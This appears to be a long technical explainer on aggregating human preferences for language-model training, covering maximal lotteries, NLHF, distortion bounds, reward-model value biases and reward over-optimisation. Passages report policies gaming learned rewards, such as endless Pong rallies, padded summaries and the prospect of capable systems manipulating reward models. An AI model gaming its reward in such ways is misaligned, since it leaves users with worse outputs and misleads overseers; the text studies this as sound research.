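Call the share of people who prefer y to z, minus the share who prefer z to y, the margin of y over z. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p such that, for every other set of probabilities q,

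average margin of a response drawn from p over a response drawn from q ≥ 0

There is always a strategy for picking a response that no rival strategy, random or not, can beat on average. Halpern and colleagues note that this is also the best strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a response and the payoff is the margin.

In the cycle, each reply beats one of the others by a margin of one third and loses to the other by the same margin. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the lottery draws A, B and C. Against a rival that always picks A, the lottery gains c/3 on average from drawing C and loses b/3 from drawing B, so it avoids a net loss only if c is at least b. The same reasoning for rivals that always pick B or C requires a to be at least c and b to be at least a. All three probabilities must therefore equal one third.

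A maximal lottery picks the options with unequal probabilities when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The lottery picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. A reward model fitted to the same win rates would rank B first, although most people prefer A to B.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this to language models. The developer fits a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer the first. Training then looks for the policy whose worst result against any rival policy is as good as possible:

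maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here P is the chance that people prefer a response from π to one from π′. The name refers to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. With a single prompt, a fixed list of responses and no penalty for diverging from the reference model, the solution is the maximal lottery. For open-ended text, developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the policy competes against responses from its earlier versions. Halpern and colleagues describe a version that penalizes each player for its KL divergence from the reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique.

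Suppose the reference model writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In the symmetric cycle, RLHF keeps those proportions because it gives the three replies equal scores, so a rival that always wrote C would win 62% of comparisons against the RLHF policy. The unpenalised NLHF policy writes each reply a third of the time and wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival. The next section covers NLHF's guarantee about average welfare.

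When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery picks it every time, so its randomness is not a way of sharing answers fairly between groups. If people split sixty to forty between A and B, and those are the only choices, the lottery always picks A. NLHF is also still mediated input, because the preference model has to estimate how people would judge pairs that nobody has compared.

Randomising answers also has drawbacks. Two people who ask the same question can get different replies for no reason, and whichever reply in the cycle appears, two thirds of people would have preferred another. That may be acceptable for tone, but it is harder to defend when the cycle concerns what an assistant should refuse to do.

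Training is also harder because the best reply changes as the opposing policy changes. The best reply to a policy that always writes A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. A policy that learned only to beat its latest version could therefore cycle through the three forever. Self-play methods need averaging, a penalty or something similar to converge.

Finally, a developer who uses a preference model instead of a reward model loses a score that other projects can reuse. A preference model can also compare responses from new policies, but it predicts only which of two responses people would prefer. Ranking 64 candidate answers takes 64 scores from a reward model, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016 predictions. If those predictions form a cycle among the top answers, there is still no single best answer.

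## How much welfare is lost when only comparisons are seen

A comparison records which response someone preferred but not by how much. Training on comparisons alone can therefore lower the average utility people get from a policy, where utility is how much a response is worth to a person. In the example of the dog's medicine, training towards the curt reply gave people an average utility of 5.0 out of 10, when the sympathetic reply would have given them 6.8. The loss in that case is the ratio of 6.8 to 5.0, or 1.36. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio it can produce.

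### From rankings to noisy choices

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to study elections in which voters rank the candidates. Suppose 51 voters value candidate X at 0.01 and Y at 0, while 49 value Y at 1 and X at 0. A majority vote elects X, whose average value is 0.0051, although Y's is 0.49, about 96 times as much. Weakening the 51 voters' preference further could make this ratio arbitrarily large without changing any ranking.

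Researchers usually keep the ratio finite by restricting each voter's utilities, for example by requiring them to add up to one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) reports that the Borda rule still has infinite distortion in this setting, and that the distortion of any rule, even a randomised one, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of candidates. A language model can write a practically unlimited number of responses, so bounds like these would offer no reassurance.

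Gölz and colleagues get much better bounds by assuming that people's choices are partly random. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model:

P(a person prefers y to z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(y) − u(z))))

Here u is that person's utility, and β, the choice sharpness, is how strongly a difference in utility affects the choice. At β = 5, a person picks the response they value more 99.3% of the time if the two utilities differ by 1, but only 51% of the time if they differ by 0.01.

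This randomness is useful because it makes weak preferences count for less. If the hundred voters chose this way at β = 5, the 51 who barely prefer X would split almost evenly and the 49 who love Y would nearly all pick it, so Y would win 74% of the vote. If one person could answer the same question many times with fresh randomness each time, a developer could work out that person's utilities exactly from the frequencies, apart from a constant. But a developer usually has single answers from many people whose utilities differ, and sees only the average.

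Gölz and colleagues then define a method's distortion as

the largest possible value of (highest average utility that any allowed policy could reach) / (average utility that the method's policy delivers)

An allowed policy is one whose KL divergence from the reference model is within a fixed limit. Distortion is measured in the worst case across all populations, reference models, limits and mixes of compared responses. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so it leaves out errors from having too little data. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

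### A loss that no method can avoid

If each person answers one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest 4.6 as a plausible value of β, because people would then choose the worst response over the best one 1% of the time. They call 2.34 "a quite reasonable worst-case guarantee".

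The proof constructs a population whose comparisons contain no useful information. Take β = 5 and 1,000 people. Twenty of them value one niche response at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 980 value the niche response at 0 and each of the others at about 0.008, so they are nearly indifferent and choose almost at random. When all 1,000 people compare the niche response with any other, it gets about 20 votes from the minority and about 480 from the majority, and the two responses tie at 500 votes each.

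The other responses also tie with one another, because nobody has a preference among them. Every win rate is therefore 50%, and the developer cannot identify the niche response from any amount of comparison data. Its average utility is 0.020, which is 2.5 times the 0.0079 average of each other response. With 100 responses, a guess would find it 1% of the time. With only two, a guess would find it half the time, and the niche response would be worth only 1.4 times as much as a guess on average, so the full loss requires many responses.

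The tie occurs because the stronger a preference already is, the less a further increase changes how people vote. Someone in the minority votes for the niche response 49 percentage points more often than chance, and someone in the majority votes for it one point less often than chance, so one person in the minority offsets 49 in the majority. But each person in the minority has as much at stake as 124 people in the majority, which is 2.5 times as large as their relative effect on the vote.

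A larger β increases this loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain that as β rises, people's choices follow the order of their utilities more reliably but eventually reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Annotators who never make a mistake would therefore be the least informative about the strength of their preferences. But when β is small, annotators are very noisy and the developer needs many more comparisons. At β = 0.1, even someone who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one only 52.5% of the time.

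Asking each person several questions could in principle break the ties, since people who choose the niche response once are slightly more likely to choose it again. Common methods ignore these patterns. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other by majority. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, the same bound applies to any method that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most 1/m, where m is the number of responses. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries meet this condition, so the bound covers reward models and NLHF.

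### Why NLHF reaches the limit

NLHF, which trains a policy to be preferred at least half the time against any other policy, has the lowest distortion in the table. The short proof uses the same property of choices as the construction above.

The Bradley–Terry curve is steepest when two utilities are equal. At β = 5, a small difference in utility changes the chance of choosing a response at a rate of 1.25 per unit of utility, but going all the way from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 raises it by only 0.493. These two slopes give an upper bound on any win rate. For any utilities u(y) and u(z) between 0 and 1,

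P(y preferred to z) − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · u(y) − 0.493 · u(z)

Now let y come from the NLHF policy and z from the best allowed policy, the one with the highest average utility. The NLHF policy holds its own against every allowed rival, including this one, so on average the left side is at least zero. Averaging the right side over people and responses gives

0 ≤ 1.25 · (average utility under NLHF) − 0.493 · (average utility under the best policy)

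The best policy can therefore achieve at most 1.25/0.493 ≈ 2.53 times as much welfare as NLHF. For general β, the slopes are β/4 and 1/(1 + e^−β) − 1/2, and their ratio is the expression above.

The argument holds for any reference model, any KL limit and any mix of compared responses, as long as the mix includes every pair. NLHF can be run without knowing anyone's utilities or the value of β. It does no better than other methods on the population with the niche response, because all policies tie there and NLHF could return any of them.

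Developers normally apply a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit on divergence from the reference model. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy trained with a penalty is also the best one under a limit equal to its own divergence. The guarantee then compares the NLHF policy only with policies that are no further from the reference model. It would still hold if the penalty were so heavy that the policy barely changed and people were hardly better off than with the reference model, so it doesn't help developers choose the penalty.

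### What a reward model loses without a KL limit

With no KL limit, a policy trained against a reward model eventually always gives the response with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that this policy's distortion is at most the square of the expression above and, for large β, at least about β, which is twice the distortion of NLHF. Their exact bounds are 3.5 and 6.4 at β = 5, compared with a distortion of 2.5 for NLHF, and 8.0 and 25 at β = 10, compared with 5.0. At β = 1 the difference is small, with a distortion between 1.12 and 1.17 for the reward model and 1.08 for NLHF.

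The extra loss arises because a reward model ranks two responses by how well each does against the pool, not against each other. Here is a version of the paper's example for β = 5, with three new responses.

| Share of people | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.58 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 95.5% | 0 | 0 | Just over 0.01 |
| Average | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

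P and Q tie, and R narrowly beats Q, so R gets the highest Borda score if nearly every comparison involves Q, although P is worth about 3.5 times as much on average. The people in the top row like P a good deal but like Q even more, so they nearly always vote against P in the comparisons they are asked to make. Their choices reduce P's score even though they would much rather have P than R.

### How the KL limit can make the loss much larger

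Without a limit, a reward model's errors about mediocre responses don't matter if it scores a very good response highest. But a limit may put that response out of reach, leaving the policy to choose among the others. Gölz and colleagues show that a reward model's distortion can then grow exponentially in β. Their example also needs only three responses, or three kinds of response, and could look like this at β = 5.

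| Share of people | Value of S | Value of T | Value of U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

71% of people prefer S to T. Almost everyone prefers U to both, with S winning 3.2% of its comparisons against U and T winning 3.6%. T does slightly better because the 3% of people who love it nearly always choose it, while the other 97% choose S over U only a little more often than T over U. If U makes up 99% of the pool, the comparisons with U determine the Borda scores, and the reward model ranks T above S. It fits the direct comparison between S and T poorly because that pair hardly ever appears in the data.

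Suppose that the reference model writes S and T half the time each and almost never writes U. A KL limit of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, lets the policy switch entirely to S or entirely to T but keeps U rare. Training against the reward model produces T, which has an average utility of 0.03, whereas S has an average utility of 0.194, 6.5 times as much. NLHF would choose S, since most people prefer it to T.

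As β increases, a smaller minority is enough to lift T above S. In the construction, the majority's value for S falls as 1/β, while the minority's share and the average value of T both fall roughly as e^−β. At β = 10, the majority values S at 0.1 and two people in 10,000 who love T are enough to lift it above S, so the average value of S is 500 times that of T.

DPO has the same distortion as a reward model. With unlimited data and a policy that can represent any probabilities, its implicit scores match the reward model's, so the same reference model and penalty weight λ give the same policy. DPO would therefore also choose T in this example.

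Both methods can do even worse if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, for example because a developer often pairs certain responses with each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that a reward model's distortion then has no upper bound for any value of β, while the guarantee for NLHF still holds. They point out that Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting the same Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between two models' answers. Its pairs are not independent either, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the top-ranked model could be worth much less to the average user than one below it.

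### When the comparisons come from the reference model

The example depends on U making up 99% of the responses annotators compare while the reference model practically never writes it. Even a probability of one in a million would be too high, because a KL limit of 0.69 would still let the policy write U about 7% of the time, which alone is worth more than writing T every time. At β = 10, U would also have to make up more than 99.99% of the responses compared.

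Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when annotators compare responses drawn from the reference model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for RLHF with clipped rewards, meaning scores that the developer keeps within a fixed range. In this case, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The exponential loss therefore comes from a mismatch between the pool of compared responses and the reference model, not from reward models as such. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so the newer one refines the earlier result more than it disputes it.

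Oko and colleagues find that when there is a mismatch, distortion grows roughly as β times B over a representative range of penalties. B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the pool and its probability under the reference model. B is 4.6 if no response is more than 100 times as likely in one as in the other, and only doubles, to 9.2, if the ratio can reach 10,000. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* for general readers concludes that the loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme", and that diversity among users does not usually make RLHF break down.

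The source of the compared responses therefore matters in practice. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between responses from models trained on demonstrations, which is close to the favourable case. Developers who use DPO often train on a public dataset of responses from another model, so the mismatch may be much larger. The result for matched data also relies on clipping the scores, so it may not apply to standard DPO, which doesn't clip them.

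Matched comparisons remove the exponential gap between the two methods, but they don't show that the methods are equally good, because a constant-factor difference can remain. The lower bound for the Borda rule is still about β, twice the loss under NLHF, although the worst-case examples that establish it again involve an unusual pool.

### How far to trust the worst case

Distortion is a ratio, so it can be large even when the loss is small. In the example with the niche response, the ratio is 2.5, but people lose an average of only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on what counts as zero. If everyone valued every response 0.5 higher, each person's choices would stay the same, but the averages would be 0.520 and 0.508 and the ratio would fall to 1.02. The proportional loss is therefore much smaller than the bound suggests when most of the available responses are at least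 decent. The bound is more relevant when the question is whether anyone gets a useful answer at all.

The results also assume that one person's 0.8 is worth as much as another's, since otherwise average utility has no clear meaning. The model gives everyone the same β, so the strength of a preference shows only in how consistently a person chooses. Suppose an annotator values one response at 1 and another at 0, but is tired and answers half the questions at random. That annotator will pick the better response about 75% of the time. At β = 5, an attentive person would choose it at the same rate if they valued the two responses only 0.22 apart. Careful people would therefore count for more than careless ones, even if they cared no more about the outcome.

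Real mistakes may also not follow the formula. Christiano and colleagues allowed for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time, however large the difference. Such annotators would never reach the 99.3% accuracy that β = 5 implies. The guarantee for NLHF depends on the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, so a different pattern of mistakes would change the numbers.

Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time, with a policy that can give each response any probability the KL limit allows. A ratio that holds for every prompt also holds for the total over all prompts, so the guarantee is no weaker with many prompts. In practice, the worst populations will not turn up on every prompt, so the overall loss should be smaller than the worst case. A reward model or preference model also makes errors when it has to estimate people's choices from similar prompts and responses. The analysis leaves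 out these errors, which occur in addition to the distortion.

The loss is also small when people mostly agree. Brodkey and colleagues compare the average welfare if each person received their own favourite response with the average under the best single policy for everyone. With enough data, NLHF falls short of that best policy by at most the gap between these averages, multiplied by one less than the distortion bound. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the gap is 0.05. At β = 5, NLHF then loses at most 1.53 times 0.05, or about 0.08, and delivers at least 0.82. The worst-case ratio alone would guarantee only 0.36.

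Distortion compares a method with the best single policy, which can itself be poor. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups and two responses, where each group values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Every policy that treats everyone alike averages 0.5, so each has a distortion ratio of 1, meaning no distortion. Giving each group its favourite would average 1, so a method with no distortion can still deliver only half of the possible welfare.

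Brodkey and colleagues also measured losses using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per respondent, trained policies on those comparisons, and used held-out ratings to calculate how satisfied people would be with the results. For each group of respondents, they divided the average rating under that group's best fixed lottery over the coffees by the average under the trained policy. In the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 for NLHF and 1.08 for their own method, which can serve different coffees to different groups.

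A ratio of 1.28 means that the worst-off group got about 22% less than its own best lottery would have given it. That is a sizable loss, but part of it comes from using the same lottery for everyone, not from the missing information about intensity. The ratings came from people, but the comparisons were simulated, and four coffees are much simpler than the responses a language model can write. The study therefore doesn't show how much welfare the users of an AI system lose because of a reward model. A second, exploratory study used six text answers to one question, but a language model generated the ratings.

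### What richer questions recover

The unavoidable loss comes from the kind of data developers collect, so different data could reduce it. Halpern and colleagues explain that, even with only two responses, win rates cannot reliably identify the one with the higher average utility unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. If it did, each extra unit of utility would add the same number of votes, so counting votes would be enough.

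Win rates fail to identify how utility is distributed, as well as its average. Suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first, because it benefits everyone equally. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, ranks it higher, since for two people, one from each half, the products are 4 and 3. A developer cannot calculate such a measure from single comparisons, because a 50% win rate is equally consistent with a population that is indifferent and one that is split between strong opposing preferences.

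Asking each person to compare the same two responses twice can distinguish these populations. If everyone is indifferent, people will repeat their answer half the time. If half the people value the first response at 1 and the second at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way, people will repeat their answer about 99% of the time at β = 5. Repeated questions like those that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for detecting non-attitudes would therefore also provide information about how strongly people prefer a response, as long as they aren't just repeating an answer they remember.

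The two questions need not be identical. Halpern and colleagues describe work on models in which each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In these models, one comparison per person is not enough to apply an egalitarian measure, but under mild conditions, two are enough to recover the whole distribution of types of people. A developer could then optimise for average utility, Nash welfare or any other measure.

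Suppose each person compares the niche response with two of the other responses and chooses independently each time. About 25.5% will choose the niche response both times, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. No other response shows this excess, so with unlimited data the developer could use it to identify the preference. But half a percentage point is hard to detect on a labelling budget, because the developer would need around 30,000 people for the excess to reach two standard errors.

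Developers may already have some of this information. InstructGPT's 40 annotators each ranked thousands of responses, but the standard fit pools all the choices without regard to who made them, which discards the patterns in each person's answers. Recording who gave each answer takes almost no effort and would reveal a great deal about the intensity of those 40 contractors' preferences, though not about the preferences of people the developer never asked.

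Asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal information that pairwise comparisons miss. Halpern and colleagues report that in a model where people have unobserved utilities, this gives nearly complete information under suitable conditions. Suppose people choose according to the usual extension of Bradley–Terry, in which the chance of picking each response is proportional to exp(βu). When the niche response is shown with two of the others, it gets 33.8% of the votes and the others get 33.1% each, even though the same people produce an exact tie in every pair. The difference is again small, so the developer would still need tens of thousands of answers to detect it.

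InstructGPT's annotators gave even more detailed answers by ranking several responses at once, but splitting the rankings into pairs lost some of that detail. Win rates computed from the pairs no longer show that the person who put one response first also put another last.

Halpern and colleagues note that response time can also indicate how strong a preference is, and that software can record it without asking anything extra. If someone chooses between two short replies in two seconds, the choice was probably easy, whereas thirty seconds of hesitation may mean that the replies seemed about equally good. But people also take longer over long or difficult text, and some read slowly or take breaks. A developer would have to separate these causes from the strength of the preference. Annotators who are paid per label also have a reason to answer everything quickly.

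None of these questions provides a way to compare utilities between people. Repeated answers show how large a preference is relative to the randomness in that person's choices, and response times show how quickly a person answered relative to their usual speed. Before averaging, the developer still has to decide how much weight to give a decisive person's preferences relative to those of someone who hesitates over everything.

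## How training against the score departs from what people want

Distortion does not include the errors a reward model makes on responses unlike any that annotators compared. Some of these errors come from the language model it is built on rather than from people. Training then pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates.

### Values inherited from the base model

Most reward models start as language models, so they have already been trained on a large amount of text before they are trained on any human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this earlier training affects the scores.

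Their method uses questions with one-word answers, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the reward model's vocabulary as an answer, so they can identify the highest- and lowest-scoring answers exactly. Members of the group had earlier applied this method to two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

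To see how general this was, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored only words from lists that psychologists use to measure values. These words concern either agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "freedom"), or communion, meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. Communion words scored high in both families. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

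The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflect values and not just a bias toward certain words. Llama-based models also ranked words about authority higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher, but they did so for both the best thing and the worst thing, so those differences may have little to do with values.

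Before any reward modelling, the Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model, using the equation behind DPO, which treats the ratio of two models' probabilities as an implicit score. Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

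The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Christian and colleagues trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using identical preference data and settings, and checked the scores every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data shrank the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even then, a gap remained between each of these models and one built on a third base model, Qwen, which leaned further towards communion than Gemma.

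A large developer can collect that much data. InstructGPT's rankings yield at least 198,000 pairs, although pairs from the same ranking overlap, so they carry less information than separate comparisons. But agency and communion are only two of the dimensions on which base models might differ, and Christian and colleagues point out that correcting many at once may take more data.

Training can apply the same bias twice, once through the reference model and once through the reward model. Suppose annotators are evenly split between "Freedom" and "Love", but the reference model produces "Freedom" twice as often, and a reward model built on the same base model scores "Freedom" 0.2 points higher. With a KL penalty weight λ of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(2), or about 7.4, so it produces "Freedom" about 15 times as often as "Love". The KL penalty can't correct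 this, because it pulls the policy back toward a reference model with the same bias.

How much this affects a finished assistant is still unclear. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models, and people seldom ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word. Annotators' comparisons probably include few such questions, so the base model can influence the answers most there. The retraining also adjusted only a small set of added parameters, which may have preserved more of the base model than training the whole model would.

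### Whose opinions the scores match

Differences between base models matter more if they favour some people's views over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives*, the study that compared reward models with social groups, offers a way to check this by turning scores into something like a survey result. The reward model scores each possible answer to a survey question, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

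share of answer c = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the answers)

Suppose three answers, running from "agree" through "unsure" to "disagree", score 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. If 40%, 35% and 25% of people gave those answers, the study works out how much of one distribution would have to shift, and how far along the scale, to reproduce the other. It divides this by the largest possible shift and subtracts the result from 1, so that a perfect match is 1. The match here is 0.79. (For answers with no natural order, the study uses another standard measure of distance.)

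The study applied this to seven open reward models. On questions from PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 for the worst model to 0.93 for the best. On 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, the models best matched people from the South with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst. The match varied more between models than between groups, so the lowest-ranked group may not be far behind the others.

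The models' orderings of the groups had an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was strong for income (0.91), weak for ethnicity (0.30) and almost absent for American citizenship (0.05). So the claim that reward models favour the same groups holds much better for some social divisions than for others.

A reward model that scores every answer equally can also match people well. If the three answers above had equal scores, each would have a share of a third, and the match with the same people would be 0.925. That is higher than the 0.79 of the first reward model, which ranked the answers in the same order as the public. Some of the difference between 0.73 and 0.93 may therefore come from how far apart a model's scores are, not from whose opinions they favour. Wide gaps between scores do matter in training, because they produce a one-sided policy,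 but that is a different problem from favouring the wrong people.

The study tested whether describing a group in the prompt, for example by adding that the speaker lives in the South, would correct the mismatch. The description barely changed the scores, and most reward models matched a group better without it.

### When the score rises and approval falls

Errors like these matter because training pushes the policy toward responses with high scores, and some of the highest scores are mistakes. The errors would do limited damage if they were scattered at random over responses that the policy rarely writes.

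An early example comes from the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. Normally, while the agent trained, people compared short clips of its recent behaviour and software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. As a test, the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start. In the video game Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves. A beginner's clips probably contain many lost points and few long rallies, so the early comparisons would have given the reward model little evidence about whether an endless rally is good.

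In that test, a program that knew the game's true score made the comparisons. The comparisons were correct, so the error came from how the reward model generalized from them.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues observed the same thing with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. At ordinary settings this worked well. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation.

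Researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for diverging from the reference model, and asked people to judge the resulting summaries. A little training improved the summaries. With more training, people approved of them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people judged the higher-scoring summaries to be worse. This is called over-optimisation, which means training so hard against a learned score that the score rises while human approval falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

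Such an error can begin with length. The policies learned to write longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, people's preference for the summaries dropped by about five percentage points. Most of the improvement remained, but a score that rewards length keeps rewarding it after extra words stop helping.

### Two formulas for over-optimisation

Locating the turning point precisely takes far more human judgements than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They then fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these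 labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model could score any response quickly, they could track the true score throughout optimisation.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but it changes which responses come out, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from the starting policy, closely followed

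best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

Here a and b (α and β in the paper) are positive numbers fitted to the results, with different values for each method. Roughly, a measures how fast the true score rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation later lowers it.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, with a gain of 1.0. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. If the developer chooses the best of 60,000 instead, d rises to 3.2 and the gain falls to 0.66, even though the chosen response has a higher learned score. The gain reaches zero at twice the peak distance. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain declines more gently and reaches zero at 2.7 times the peak distance.

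Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it after seeing those results.

They distinguish two causes of the shortfall. The first is ordinary noise. If the learned score is the true score plus an independent random error, choosing the highest scores partly means choosing lucky errors. When both follow a bell curve and the error has half the variance of the true score, the true score rises on average by two thirds of any gain in the learned score. Because the true score still rises, noise of this kind cannot make people worse off.

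For the true score to fall, the learned score must also stop tracking it outside the range of the data. In the earlier example of four replies, the learned score included an unwanted bonus of about 0.2 points for every extra 100 words. This did little harm among replies of 40 to 300 words, but a 3,000-word reply would score about 5.4 points more than a 300-word reply of equal warmth. At λ = 1, training would multiply the longer reply's probability relative to the shorter one's by more than 200.

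Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak true score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a great deal, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. A policy with six billion parameters had less to gain than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher true score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warn against relying on this result for much more capable systems, which might manipulate a reward model in ways that none of the policies they tested could.

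The gold model probably makes some of the same mistakes as the smaller reward models, because all of them are built on versions of GPT-3. Real people would not share those mistakes, so the results may understate how far people's approval falls. The experiment also treats the labels as correct, which leaves out the unstable and ambiguous judgements described earlier.

### How much more data helps

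Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with recent models to find out how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. Their theory treats the quality of responses as draws from a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest, so it can do no better than to choose the best response it has data on. The best of many draws improves very slowly. On average, the best of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9 above it. From this they prove that no method can gain more than

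σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL limit and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the second term is 7.6, so letting the policy move beyond a KL divergence of 7.6 cannot raise the limit and gives the policy more room to exploit errors. More comparisons raise the limit very slowly. In the idealised theory, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

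In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, barely more than the 99.0% explained by a curve in log M, while growth in proportion to M explained only 57%. For the larger reward models, the square root fitted better than log M. The pattern held when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

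Even with hundreds of thousands of comparisons and newer models, there is therefore still a limit to how far a developer can usefully optimise. The experiment focuses on the height of the peak, so it gives less information about how steeply quality falls beyond it. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak by looking up the gold score at every stage. A developer whose gold standard is human approval would have to ask people for more judgments to find the peak.

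Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using the language model GPT-4 in place of people to judge responses. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how GPT-4's approval changed as these policies moved away from the reference model. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple curve in KL divergence, although a simple curve in the square root of KL divergence did about as well as the formula. A correction for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models extrapolated more from simple features such as length.

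### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

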